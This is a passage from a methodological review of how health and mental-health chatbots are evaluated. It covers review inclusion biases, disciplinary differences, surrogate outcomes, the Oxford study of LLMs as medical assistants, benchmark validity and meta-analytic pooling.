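A review's inclusion criteria can determine its results. For example, *Technical Metrics Used to Evaluate Health Care Chatbots* (Abd-Alrazaq, Safi and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 65 studies of chatbots for many kinds of health problem. It included only studies that reported a technical evaluation, so it cannot show how common technical evaluation is. Other reviews have the same limitation with different measures.

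| Review | Rule for including studies | Result that the rule favours |
|---|---|---|
| Jabir and colleagues | Had to report health outcomes | All 32 studies measured a clinical outcome |
| Wilson and Marasoiu | Had to show a health impact | Randomised trials were the most common design (12 of 32) |
| Bin Sawad and colleagues | Had to test the system with people | 25 of 26 studies measured user experience |
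| Gong and colleagues | Search terms included "scale" and "questionnaire" | 126 of 132 studies used questionnaires or scales |

Jabir and colleagues were reviewing whether chatbots work, not comparing disciplines, so it made sense for their rule to exclude studies that measured only the accuracy of a chatbot's replies. They also did not directly search the ACL Anthology, IEEE or ACM databases, where such studies often appear. Their figure of 1% is therefore poor evidence that health researchers neglect technical performance.

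Gong and colleagues excluded studies of patients with physical illness, severe mental illness or substance use disorders, to focus on people who did not need professional medical care. Their search also removed any paper with the word "disease" in its title, keywords or abstract. Either rule would have excluded a trial of a chatbot for people with both heart disease and depression. Their review is therefore a poor source for how medical researchers evaluate chatbots, though a good one for the range of measures used in studies of milder problems.

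Reviewers also put the same measure into different categories. Abd-Alrazaq and colleagues count as technical any nonclinical measure of the chatbot itself, including users' ratings of its usability and empathy. By this definition, usability was the most common technical measure, used in 37 of the 65 studies. Only eight studies measured classification accuracy, which is closer to what most people would call technical. Jabir and colleagues count only objective measures of the system's performance as technical, so they classify even a user's report of a crash as user experience.

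The definition of technical evaluation has a large effect on the percentages. If Jabir and colleagues had counted all their user experience measures as technical, the technical share would have risen from 1% to 38% with no change in the studies themselves. That 38% is an upper limit, because the broader definition might not cover some of those measures, such as general attitudes to technology. Still, a reader who compared the two reviews without checking their definitions might think that technical evaluation had almost disappeared between 2020 and 2023.

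### What a database says about an author

The comparison by Cho, Rai and colleagues avoids some of these problems because they applied the same rules to both groups. Its weakness is that it uses databases to represent disciplines, which mixes psychology with medicine and human-computer interaction with the rest of computer science. As they point out, PubMed covers psychology, psychiatry and informatics as well as medicine. The Woebot study that measured users' bond with the chatbot would count as medical research because it appeared in a journal that PubMed covers, although it didn't test whether anyone's health improved. Of the 59 computer science papers, 35 came from ACM, which publishes much of the research in human-computer interaction.

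Researchers also choose where to publish after they have decided what to measure, and often after they have seen the results. A team that has run a trial will probably submit the results to a medical journal, where reviewers know how to judge trials, while a team with BLEU scores is more likely to choose a language processing conference. Papers in the two places would then differ even if the researchers' disciplines had no influence on what they measured.

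One project can also produce two papers. Suppose 20 teams each measure the quality of their chatbot's replies and the chatbot's effect on depression. Each team publishes the reply quality results at a computing conference and the depression results in a medical journal. A reviewer who counted papers would find 20 computer science papers with no health outcome and 20 medical papers with no measure of reply quality, even though every team had measured both.

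Some projects probably report their technical results and the chatbot's effects in separate papers. Jabir and colleagues suggest that researchers may have reported the missing technical outcomes elsewhere. Wilson and Marasoiu recommend that studies of a chatbot's effects refer readers to the technical paper about the same system, if there is one. But neither review estimates how many projects were split this way, so splitting could explain much of the gap or very little of it.

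### Scripts and generated text

The type of chatbot also limits what researchers can measure. Perplexity is useful for evaluating a model that generates sentences, but not a scripted chatbot, whose sentences were written by its developers. In the comparison by Cho, Rai and colleagues, no PubMed paper used a generative chatbot, which partly explains why BLEU and perplexity are absent from those papers.

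Chatbot design does not fully explain the differences between disciplines. Developers of a retrieval-based chatbot can measure how often it recognises what the user wants or picks the right reply. Of the 43 PubMed papers, 22 involved retrieval-based chatbots, but none reported that kind of performance. Other researchers have measured it in older designs. Bin Sawad and colleagues found accuracy figures between 89% and 99.2% for five chatbots, in studies that mostly predate the wide use of LLMs.

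The choice of chatbot may also depend on discipline. Cho, Rai and colleagues suggest that medical researchers may have preferred older designs because they are easier to explain and more reliable, which matters when the users are patients. If so, discipline affects the choice of measure through the choice of chatbot, and a comparison restricted to one type of chatbot would underestimate the influence of discipline. But if medical researchers used scripted chatbots only because good generative models weren't yet available to them, the difference should shrink as they adopt LLMs.

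Some evidence comes from a review by Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling*. They reviewed 20 studies of LLM chatbots for counselling, from 2020 to May 2025, and excluded rule-based chatbots. They classed eight studies as appearing in mental health journals, nine in computer science journals and conferences, and three in interdisciplinary ones. Eighteen of the 20 studies used automatic measures, including 11 that measured word overlap or diversity. People evaluated the chatbot in 18 studies, and none of the 20 reported a randomised trial.

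These totals imply a good deal of overlap between the fields. Only two studies had no automatic measure, so at least six of the eight in mental health journals must have had one. Likewise, at least seven of the nine computer science papers must have included human evaluation. None of the eight studies in mental health journals reported a clinical trial. When all the chatbots were LLMs, the two fields' studies looked more alike than the earlier comparison would suggest.

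This is weak evidence, partly because there are so few studies. The review's citations for the three kinds of journal also don't match the reference numbers of the 20 studies, so readers can't check which study belongs to which group. And only these 20 studies can be said to include no trials. They leave out the Therabot trial, which was published in March 2025, shortly before the team searched.

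Current research should provide more evidence. Golden and Aboujaoude describe a general shift from rule-based chatbots to generative ones, which now underlie many new tools. If the type of chatbot caused most of the gap, medical papers should increasingly report the quality of the model's replies. If medical researchers still leave it out when they test LLMs, that will be stronger evidence that discipline has an influence.

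### New programs and finished ones

Computer science papers more often describe a chatbot that the authors have just built. Cho, Rai and colleagues found that 41 of 73 papers (56%) in the computer science databases reported developing a model, compared with 14 of 63 (22%) in PubMed. (These totals are higher than those in the table because they include surveys and other papers.) Developers need to know whether a program gives sensible replies before they let patients use it, while a medical team that receives a finished program may reasonably assume that someone has already checked its replies.

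Abd-Alrazaq and colleagues also see technical metrics as a way to decide whether a chatbot is worth a clinical trial. A computer science paper that doesn't measure health outcomes may therefore be an early step in a longer evaluation.

The stage of development could by itself produce a gap between disciplines. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of papers that develop a chatbot measure the model's performance and 10% of other papers do, whatever the discipline. With the shares of chatbot-development papers that Cho, Rai and colleagues found, 49% of computer science papers and 26% of PubMed papers would measure it. That is a gap of 23 percentage points, even though discipline has no effect.

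The figure for PubMed was zero, not 26%. Even the 14 PubMed papers that developed a model included no automatic test of its performance. This is probably the best evidence in any of these reviews that discipline matters, because those researchers were at the stage when a computer scientist would normally run such a test. They may have published tests elsewhere, or thought them unnecessary for a simple script. But if the stage of development were the main explanation, at least a few of the 14 papers should have reported a result.

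### Different standards within the same study

Some differences that look like disagreements between disciplines also occur within a single team. Jabir and colleagues checked whether researchers had cited any evidence that their instruments were valid or reliable. Researchers had cited such evidence for 83 of the 123 clinical instruments (67%), but for only 12 of the 75 that measured user experience (16%). Nearly every study used both kinds, so the same researchers often cited evidence for their clinical instruments but not for their measures of user experience.

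This may be because researchers had better instruments for measuring symptoms than for measuring user experience. A team measuring depression can use the PHQ-9 and cite earlier studies of it, while a team asking whether people liked a particular chatbot's personality may have to write its own questions. Most instruments without supporting evidence were ones that researchers had created or adapted for their own study. Discipline could also explain the difference if most of the researchers had medical training and took user experience less seriously, but the availability of instruments is a simpler explanation.

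About three-quarters of the 203 instruments appeared in only one study, which makes results hard to pool. All of these studies tested a mental health chatbot and measured health outcomes, so differences between computer science and medicine cannot be the main reason researchers chose different instruments.

### Ethics statements and joint teams

Some evidence suggests that the disciplines work under different rules as well as using different measures. In the comparison by Cho, Rai and colleagues, 24 of the 89 papers with human evaluation did not mention ethical approval, and 21 of those 24 were from computer science. If 49 computer science papers included human evaluation, 43% of them did not mention approval, compared with 8% of the PubMed papers.

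Medical journals usually require authors to state whether an ethics committee approved the study, while practice at computing conferences has varied more. This difference could also affect what researchers measure. A computer scientist who has never applied for ethics approval may find it much easier to score replies to written messages than to recruit people with depression. A medical researcher at a university hospital may already have colleagues who handle such applications.

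The choice of measure could also affect whether a paper reports ethics approval. A team that asks a few colleagues to rate the fluency of some replies may not think it needs approval, because nobody is receiving treatment. A missing statement also doesn't prove that the team had no approval. The figures are good evidence that reporting habits differ, but only indirect evidence about why researchers choose one measure over another.

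Few teams combine the disciplines. Based on author affiliations, Cho, Rai and colleagues found that 20 of the 102 papers had joint teams: 11 in PubMed, seven in ACM and two in IEEE. None of the nine papers from the ACL Anthology and AAAI did. This fits the idea that researchers measure what they were trained to measure, since language-processing specialists may not know how to run a trial and psychiatrists may not know how to test a language model.

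If that idea is correct, joint teams should measure both model performance and health more often than other teams. Cho, Rai and colleagues do not report whether joint teams did. No PubMed paper measured model performance automatically, so none of the 11 joint papers there did. Adding authors from computer science was therefore not enough to introduce automatic measurement, at least in papers for a medical audience. This suggests that journals' expectations may matter as much as authors' skills.

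Affiliations are also an imperfect guide to authors' training. A psychologist may work in a computer science department, and many people who study commercial chatbots work for the company that makes them. An author affiliated with Woebot Health could be a clinician or an engineer. Whatever their discipline, they may have a commercial interest in the result, which could influence their choice of measure.

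Discipline is therefore a likely cause of part of the gap between language-processing research and medicine, though nobody has separated its effect from those of journals, chatbot types and stages of development. The evidence that psychology forms a third group is much weaker. None of these reviews compares psychologists' studies with those of medical researchers, and most studies that measure symptoms also measure user experience. To test the effect of discipline, researchers would have to classify papers by their authors' fields instead of by database, then compare teams that studied similar chatbots at a similar stage. They could start with the data Cho, Rai and colleagues have published on each paper, which include model type and evaluation methods. But only 14 of the PubMed papers developed a model, so the answer would be imprecise.

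## Does a good result on one kind of measure predict a good result on another?

The differences between disciplines would matter much less if their measures predicted one another, because a developer could score a chatbot's replies and be fairly sure, without a trial, that it helped patients. Researchers have tested part of this for symptom advice and found that good replies from the model poorly predicted what its users decided. There is less evidence on whether a good experience predicts better health, and the results are more mixed.

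### What a surrogate measure must do

Researchers use a surrogate measure when the outcome that matters would take too long or cost too much to measure. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, warn that a surrogate may rest on correlation alone. Correlation isn't enough, because when the chatbot changes the surrogate, users' health must also change by a predictable amount.

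Suppose 200 people with depression use a chatbot for two months. Of the 100 with mild symptoms, 60 recover, compared with 20 of the 100 with severe symptoms. Satisfaction with the chatbot doesn't affect recovery, but people with mild symptoms are more likely to be satisfied, perhaps because they have more energy for the exercises.

| | Satisfied | Satisfied and recovered | Not satisfied | Not satisfied but recovered |
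|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild symptoms | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| Severe symptoms | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| Everyone | 100 | 52 | 100 | 28 |

Satisfied users recover nearly twice as often as the others, 52% against 28%. The developers then give the chatbot a warmer tone, and the number of satisfied users rises from 100 to 160 out of 200. If they treat satisfaction as a surrogate for recovery, they will expect about 94 people to recover (160 × 0.52 + 40 × 0.28). But only severity affects recovery in this example, so 80 people recover, as before. A clinic could use satisfaction to help guess which users would recover, but not to predict how the warmer tone would affect recovery.

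A proper test needs several randomised comparisons that measure both satisfaction and depression. For each one, researchers calculate how much the chatbot raised satisfaction and lowered depression relative to the comparison group. If the chatbots that raised satisfaction most also lowered depression most, researchers could use a similar new chatbot's effect on satisfaction to predict its effect on depression. The prediction might still fail for a chatbot that raised satisfaction in a different way. For example, clearer exercises might raise satisfaction and lower depression, while flattery might only raise satisfaction.

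### Ten scenarios, with and without people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether people who use a model benefit from its medical knowledge. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. The 1,298 UK participants named conditions that could explain the symptoms and chose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The team randomly assigned each participant to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any other source, such as a search engine. The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

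| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | 34.5% at most | 44.2% at most |
| People using other sources | 47% | about 43% |

The figures for each model come from The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, and those for the control group come from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. Bean and colleagues write in their abstract that people with an LLM did "no better than the control group". This understates their results on naming conditions, which were significantly worse than the control group's.

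The result for actions matters more to health, since someone with a dangerous headache needs to reach a hospital more than they need to know its cause. On their own, the models were less accurate at choosing actions, averaging 56.3% correct. Even if every participant had copied the model's choice, accuracy would have been only about 13 percentage points higher than in the control group.

In the transcripts, the models named at least one relevant condition in 65% to 73% of conversations, well below the 94.9% they averaged when tested alone, often because people left out details. Command R+, for example, missed gallstones after a participant didn't say where the pain was. Participants also left some of the relevant conditions the models had named out of their conclusions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions, the participants adopted 1.33, and only about a third of those were correct.

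The models' replies were also a cause. According to Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026), the researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that participants gave incomplete or wrong information and that the models gave misleading information. GPT-4o treated nearly identical descriptions as an emergency in one conversation and a minor headache in another. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that replies often mixed good and bad advice, which users struggled to tell apart.

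Because the team assigned people to models at random, the results also provide a small test of whether a model's own accuracy can stand in for the accuracy of its users. When the models were tested alone, their accuracy at choosing actions differed by 16 points between the best and the worst, but people chose correctly about 43% of the time whichever model they used. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but this comparison is more informative than a correlation among the users of one model. The models' own scores didn't predict each other well either, since Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions and the worst at choosing actions.

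Exam questions did not predict users' results any better. Bean and colleagues compared the models' scores on MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions, with the scores of people using the models. The MedQA score was higher in 26 of 30 comparisons, and it was sometimes above 80% when the users' score was below 20%. They also had LLMs play the patients, but these simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results did not reflect how real people behaved. This is a problem for methods such as AutoMedic, which rely on simulated patients.

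### How far the Oxford result can be trusted

Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise online that the results for the models "alone" are somewhat misleading, because people with expertise probably wrote those queries. This is a good explanation for part of the gap, but the gap still matters because many benchmarks also use complete descriptions written by experts. Readers who take those benchmark scores as a forecast of what the public will achieve will expect too much.

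The participants were also acting out scripted scenarios. Someone with real stomach pain can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, which might make the chatbot more useful, but they may also be frightened or confused. The control group worked from the same scenarios, so acting alone doesn't easily explain why people with chatbots were worse at naming conditions.

The software tested is a more serious limitation. According to The Decoder, the team accessed the models directly, without the standing instructions that companies add to their products, and did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. The models also date from 2024. The study is strong evidence that a model's good scores do not always mean good results for its users, but it is of limited use for estimating how large that gap is for the chatbots people use now.

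A Chinese trial of DeepSeek is probably the closest thing to a repetition with newer software. Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople Large Language Model Collaboration* describes the design but gives no results. Participants read one of 48 short cases and guess what is wrong, then the researchers assign them to DeepSeek or a search engine. Asking for a guess first is a useful addition because it lets the researchers distinguish people whose wrong guess the chatbot corrected from people who gave up a correct guess because of it.

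### Newer models and better questions

Newer models can still be inconsistent. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports that when researchers entered exactly the same cases several times, GPT-5 gave both right and wrong recommendations in 42% of them. An average score doesn't show this inconsistency. A score of 60% could come from a model that is always right on 60 cases out of 100, or from one that is right 60% of the time on every case, so that whether a user gets good advice depends on luck.

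The same researchers asked the models repeatedly and kept the least urgent answer. This raised accuracy by an average of four percentage points, and by 14 points for cases that needed only self-care, because the models tend to be too cautious. The researchers warned the public not to do this, because it could hide a real emergency. Their result shows that a change can raise a benchmark score while making a chatbot more dangerous.

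*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tried to fix the problem of missing information. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before giving a final diagnosis, using either standard medical questions or questions the model chose.

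A chatbot's answer counted as correct if its list of five possible diagnoses included the one that the user later reported getting from a health professional. The four interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. Accuracy was similar with standard questions (77.5%) and freely chosen ones (72.1%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Developers can therefore recover some of what users leave out by having the chatbot interview them. However, only 1,228 people (9%) reported a diagnosis, so the chatbot's accuracy for the rest is unknown.

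The Oxford study's figure of 34.5% is the accuracy of participants' final answers, though Breda and colleagues cite it as evidence that laypeople's involvement cut the AI's diagnostic accuracy to that level. The models themselves named a relevant condition about twice as often, and that rate should be compared with the accuracy of SymptomAI's lists. SymptomAI's trial measured what the chatbot suggested, so it cannot show whether people believed the right suggestion, sought the right care or got better.

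### What a better benchmark can and cannot fix

Raman and colleagues divide the gap between benchmark results and real use into two parts. The first comes from "task assumptions", that the test conversations resemble real ones. Researchers can check these with records of conversations and then improve the benchmark. The second comes from "outcome assumptions", that the score tracks the result that matters. To check those, researchers need to know what people did after the conversation, which model replies don't show.

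They express the gap as a sum:

*performance in use − performance on the benchmark = Γ₁ + Γ₂ + Γ₃ + …*

Each Γ is the change in performance when researchers drop one assumption. Raman and colleagues illustrated this with the Oxford data on naming conditions.

| What the researchers scored | Accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to a complete description by doctors | 95% | |
| The model's answer to one message in a layperson's words | 83% | 12 |
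| The model's answer after several messages from a layperson | 64% | 19 |
| The participant's own answer | 34% | 30 |

A benchmark with ordinary people's messages and longer conversations could have revealed the first 31 points of the gap, but only a study of people's decisions could have revealed the other 30. The 64% is close to the 65% to 73% of transcripts in which a model named a relevant condition. Because both figures come from the same study, their similarity is a check on the arithmetic but not independent support.

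The even split may not generalize. The last 30 points are a remainder, so they include the effects of any other differences between the conditions. The 12- and 19-point figures would change if the researchers dropped the assumptions in a different order. The whole gap for choosing an action was only about 12 points, and Raman and colleagues did not divide it. They acknowledge that their numbers may not apply elsewhere and that some assumptions fall between the two types.

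Developers might reduce the second loss by having the model end with one clear recommendation, which could be easier to follow than a list. They would need a study with users to find out whether this worked. Raman and colleagues also suggest changing the setting, for example with reminders that help people act on the advice.

Developers can't run a clinical trial of every model version, but they could run an experiment like the Oxford one on the few versions that pass a benchmark. Such an experiment needs volunteers, but not sick people or months of follow-up. It would measure how people use a chatbot's replies to make decisions, but not how those decisions affect patients' health.

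### From what the chatbot suggests to what people do

People's reluctance to change their minds limits how much a better model can help. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on voice AI and self-diagnosis, participants chose a diagnosis and then heard the AI's recommendation. Contradiction made them think for longer, 6.0 seconds on average instead of 2.7, but they changed their diagnosis in only 45.7% of those trials. When the AI agreed with them, they changed it in 1.2% of trials.

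Suppose that 60 of 100 people start with the right diagnosis and that the AI is right 80% of the time. If people switch to the AI's answer at this rate when it contradicts them, whether it is right or wrong, about 15 will switch to the right diagnosis and five or six will abandon it, leaving about 69 who are right. Raising the AI's accuracy from 80% to 90% would bring the total to about 74, so a ten-point gain on a benchmark would help users by less than five points. Resisting the AI also protects people from bad advice, so developers shouldn't simply try to make it more persuasive.

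Fewer studies observe what people do about real symptoms. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used an LLM chatbot for health information. Thirty of the 63 said they followed its advice. With so few users, the true share could plausibly be from 36% to 60%, and the survey could not show whether people followed the good advice and ignored the bad. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a scoping review, found that the evidence on using chatbots to decide whether to seek care is largely about what people intend to do.

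A chatbot's replies can also affect care in ways that an accuracy benchmark would miss. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) examined conversations between patients and a chatbot around 956 clinic visits. Patients mentioned diagnostic tests in 8.5% of their messages, but the chatbot brought up tests in 58.2% of its replies. For medication, the figures were 11.4% and 58.9%. Some of those tests were probably worth discussing. But if a benchmark rewards suggesting tests without accounting for the downsides of testing, a model could score higher by prompting patients to ask for tests they don't need.

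### Critiques of the benchmarks themselves

A benchmark can measure an ability well but lack ecological validity, meaning that it does not reflect how people would use the system. For example, a multiple-choice exam might be a valid measure of medical knowledge but a poor test of a chatbot for the public.

*How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (Mirhosseini and Sefidgar, 2026) compares 53,587 tasks from eight benchmarks with research on how people track their health. The benchmarks include questions about people's own health records, such as glucose readings or data from a fitness watch. Tracking involves deciding what to record, then collecting the data, combining them, reflecting on them and acting. The benchmarks concentrate on analysing data that someone has already collected.

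A benchmark that supplies a finished health record leaves out earlier steps, such as deciding what to record, that limit what any later analysis can find. If a person with migraines records sleep but not meals, even a perfect analysis of the data cannot identify a food that triggers the attacks, and the benchmark does not test whether the chatbot would have suggested recording meals. Benchmark designers could test this without running a trial by adding tasks in which the chatbot must suggest what to record.

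Researchers can test models on real records instead of exam questions. Raman and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Hager and colleagues, who gave LLMs information from real hospital patients and found that the models performed up to 15% worse than on licensing exams. No patient used a chatbot in that study, so the drop shows how much the choice of test material matters even without user mistakes.

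The choice of questions may also explain why evaluations of replies give such different impressions. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a test in which a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". Yet OpenAI's recent models come close to full marks on HealthBench Consensus. The two tests use different questions and standards, so the results could both be correct, but someone who knew only one would predict the other badly.

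### Do users notice better answers?

Users' ratings may not be a good substitute for physicians' ratings, because users may not recognise which advice is accurate. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated replies by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions like those patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences and rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness. The laypeople rated all three models favourably and hardly distinguished between them.

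The relationship also differed between models. Laypeople found ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete, perhaps because those replies were longer or more technical. They trusted Gemini's replies more when physicians rated them as more accurate. The study included only ten laypeople, with an average age of about 25, so it cannot show which pattern is more common. But if the ChatGPT result is confirmed, a developer who used laypeople's ratings to choose between replies could choose the less accurate ones.

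In Yun and Bickmore's survey, people's ratings of quality and trust varied little between search engines, health websites, chatbots and other sources. People probably found it hard to judge the sources, though all of them may have been about equally good.

The chatbot design that users prefer can also be the more accurate one. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people compared an ordinary LLM with Wayfinding AI, a version that asks for context before it answers, and found Wayfinding AI more helpful. In interviews, people valued such questions even when they delayed the answer. In Breda and colleagues' study, the versions of SymptomAI that interviewed users, including a variant of Wayfinding AI, were more accurate than the version that let users lead. The two studies had different participants, so they don't show that the people who liked the questions got the more accurate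 diagnoses. But a developer who added questions because users liked them would probably have improved accuracy too.

### From engagement, satisfaction and alliance to health

People have to use a chatbot to benefit from it, but those who use it more may not benefit more. Wilson and Marasoiu report preliminary evidence that a chatbot can improve people's chances of quitting smoking, but they cite the same research when saying that engagement does not necessarily correlate with the effect. The gambling chatbot's results are consistent with this, since it had a high completion rate but no significant effect.

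A correlation between use and quitting would be hard to interpret. Smokers who are determined to quit will probably open an app more often, and they would be more likely to succeed even without it. Wilson and Marasoiu describe another study in which a chatbot affected the behaviour only of people who were already thinking about changing. Health can also affect engagement. A smoker who relapses may delete the app out of embarrassment, which makes engagement look helpful. Other users may leave because they have recovered, and this makes engagement look useless.

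Researchers could avoid much of this by adding a chatbot to a quit-smoking app for a randomly chosen group of users. If the chatbot raised both engagement and the number of people who quit, that would be much better evidence than a comparison of frequent and infrequent users. It still wouldn't prove that more people quit because they were more engaged, since the chatbot might also have given better advice. A series of such trials with different chatbots could show whether larger gains in engagement went with larger gains in quitting.

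Satisfaction does not reliably predict better health either, and the available trials are often too small to test whether the two are related. In the trial of automated phone calls for atrial fibrillation, patients were satisfied, but the trial did not show that the calls improved their health. Its confidence interval was wide enough to include a worthwhile benefit.

The best argument for measuring alliance is that it is linked to better results in therapy with human therapists. But part of that link could arise because clients who already feel better rate their therapist higher. Chatbot studies have the same problem. For example, the large Woebot study measured users' bond with the chatbot and their depression at the same time, so it doesn't show whether the bond helped anyone recover.

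A more informative study would measure alliance after two weeks and track depression from then on, adjusting for how much each person had already improved. This would separate the effect of alliance from that of earlier recovery, but not from that of motivation. To rule out motivation too, researchers would need to randomly assign people to versions that differ in warmth but teach the same exercises. If the warmer version produced a stronger bond but no extra improvement in depression, the bond would be a poor surrogate, at least when developers create it through tone.

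Professionals can also like a tool that does not improve their decisions. Raman and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Abaluck and colleagues, in which an LLM assisted health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. The workers reconsidered their diagnoses and the tests they ordered, and they preferred the notes written with the LLM's help. But they did not get better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

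## Can results from different studies be compared, pooled or applied to other people?

Suppose the three hypothetical teams had each tested a different chatbot. The first chatbot's replies are nearly as good as those of trained counsellors, the second has an average satisfaction rating of 4.2 out of 5, and users of the third improve by three PHQ-9 points more than the comparison group. Nobody could say which chatbot is best, because the results have no common scale. Converting them to percentages doesn't help, because although 4.2 is 84% of the maximum rating and three points is 11% of the PHQ-9's range, that doesn't make the second chatbot almost eight times as good as the third. Even if satisfaction and depression had each improved by 0.6 standard deviations, a clinic would have to decide how much satisfaction is worth a given fall in depression.

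Comparison is more realistic when studies measure the same construct. Researchers then often use meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies statistically.

### How a meta-analysis combines trials

Meta-analysts usually convert each trial's result into a standardised mean difference and then calculate a weighted average. In the most common approach, the random-effects model, the formulas are:

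*pooled effect = sum of (weight × effect) ÷ sum of weights*

*weight = 1 ÷ (v + τ²)*

Here v is the variance in a trial's result due to chance, which is smaller in larger trials, and τ² is the variance of the true effects between trials.

In an invented example, a trial with 400 people finds an effect of 0.2 and a trial with 100 people finds 0.8. Their values of v are about 0.01 and 0.04. If the true effects were identical, τ² would be 0, the larger trial would count four times as much and the average would be 0.32. But chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A common method gives a τ² of about 0.16, which makes the weights almost equal and raises the average to 0.48. Giving small trials this much weight is a problem if researchers publish them mainly when they succeed.

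Variation beyond chance is called heterogeneity. For k trials, researchers often measure it with I²:

*Q = sum of (effect − average)² ÷ v*

*I² = (Q − (k − 1)) ÷ Q*

Q uses the average calculated with τ² set to 0. In the example, Q is 7.2 and I² is 86%, so about 86% of the variation in the results reflects something other than chance. I² does not measure how much the true effects differ. Results from very large trials vary so little by chance that I² can be high even if the true effects are nearly the same.

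A prediction interval is more useful to someone deciding whether to use a chatbot. It estimates where the true effect would lie in a new setting similar to those studied:

*prediction interval = pooled effect ± t × √(τ² + SE²)*

SE is the standard error of the pooled effect, and t is slightly above 2 when there are many trials. A confidence interval describes only uncertainty about the average effect, so it can be narrow even when chatbots work well in some places and not at all in others.

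*Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) pooled 27 trials that measured depression. The average effect was 0.55 in favour of the chatbots, with a confidence interval from 0.40 to 0.70 and a prediction interval from −0.13 to 1.23. Although the prediction interval includes zero, these figures imply some average benefit in about 95% of settings if the true effects follow a normal distribution.

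Gong, Yao and colleagues then removed five trials with unusual results. I² fell from 78% to 46%, and the prediction interval, now 0.21 to 1.10, no longer included zero. They saw this as a sign of robustness, but they had picked out those trials because their results differed from the rest, so the remaining results were bound to look more consistent. A clinic that adopts a chatbot can't know in advance whether its own results will be unusual too.

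### The same benefit with different effect sizes

Standardised differences can mislead even when every trial uses the PHQ-9. The table shows three invented trials.

| Trial | Extra fall in PHQ-9 score | Standard deviation | Standardised mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 points | 5 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 points | 3 | 1.0 |
| C | 4 points | 6 | 0.67 |

A and B differ only in how much their patients' scores varied. Patients in C benefited most, yet C ranks below B. A meta-analysis of A and B could also report heterogeneity, even though the benefit in points was the same in both.

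Researchers can avoid this by pooling the results in points if all the trials used the same questionnaire. *Effects of Mental Health Interventions on Depressive Symptoms, Anxiety, and Sleep Quality*, a meta-analysis of interventions for university students, not specifically chatbots, did this for seven trials. PHQ-9 scores fell by an average of 2.21 points more with the interventions, with a prediction interval from −1.20 to 5.63. The effects still varied between trials, but clinicians can relate 2.21 points to patients' scores more easily than they can relate a number of standard deviations.

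Standardising can also introduce errors. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 trials using standardised differences, although all 11 had used the PHQ-9. It gave the 2017 Woebot trial an effect of 3.30, which would mean that the average Woebot user had milder symptoms than 99.9% of the e-book group. Fitzpatrick and colleagues, who ran the trial, had reported 0.44.

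The likely cause is a misread table. Fitzpatrick and colleagues printed the final averages, 11.14 and 13.67, with their standard errors, 0.71 and 0.81, in brackets, where many papers print standard deviations. A standard error measures the uncertainty of an average and is much smaller than the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ. Treating the standard errors as standard deviations, with the usual correction for small samples, gives an effect size of 3.30. Dividing the difference between the averages by the standard deviation at the start of the trial, about six points, gives 0.42.

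This one number affected several of the meta-analysis's results. Without the trial, I² fell from 87% to 60%. Huang, Li and colleagues also found an effect of 1.90 for chatbots that scored high on giving feedback and 0.21 for those that scored low. The Woebot trial was in the high-scoring group, so a developer might invest in better feedback largely because of a misread column. If the results had been pooled in points, the trial's difference of 2.5 points would have looked ordinary, but the misreading would still have given the trial too much weight.

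### Generative and rule-based chatbots

The *Journal of Medical Internet Research* published two meta-analyses of chatbot trials in 2025. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, 2025) pooled trials of generative chatbots and hybrids, while Du and colleagues pooled trials of rule-based and LLM chatbots separately. Their results might seem to show which type of chatbot works better. In the table, positive numbers favour the chatbot, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

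| | Zhang: generative or hybrid | Du and colleagues: rule-based | Du and colleagues: LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| Effect on depression | 0.49 (0.03 to 0.96) | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) |
| I² for depression | about 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Effect on anxiety | 0.43 (−0.18 to 1.03) | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |

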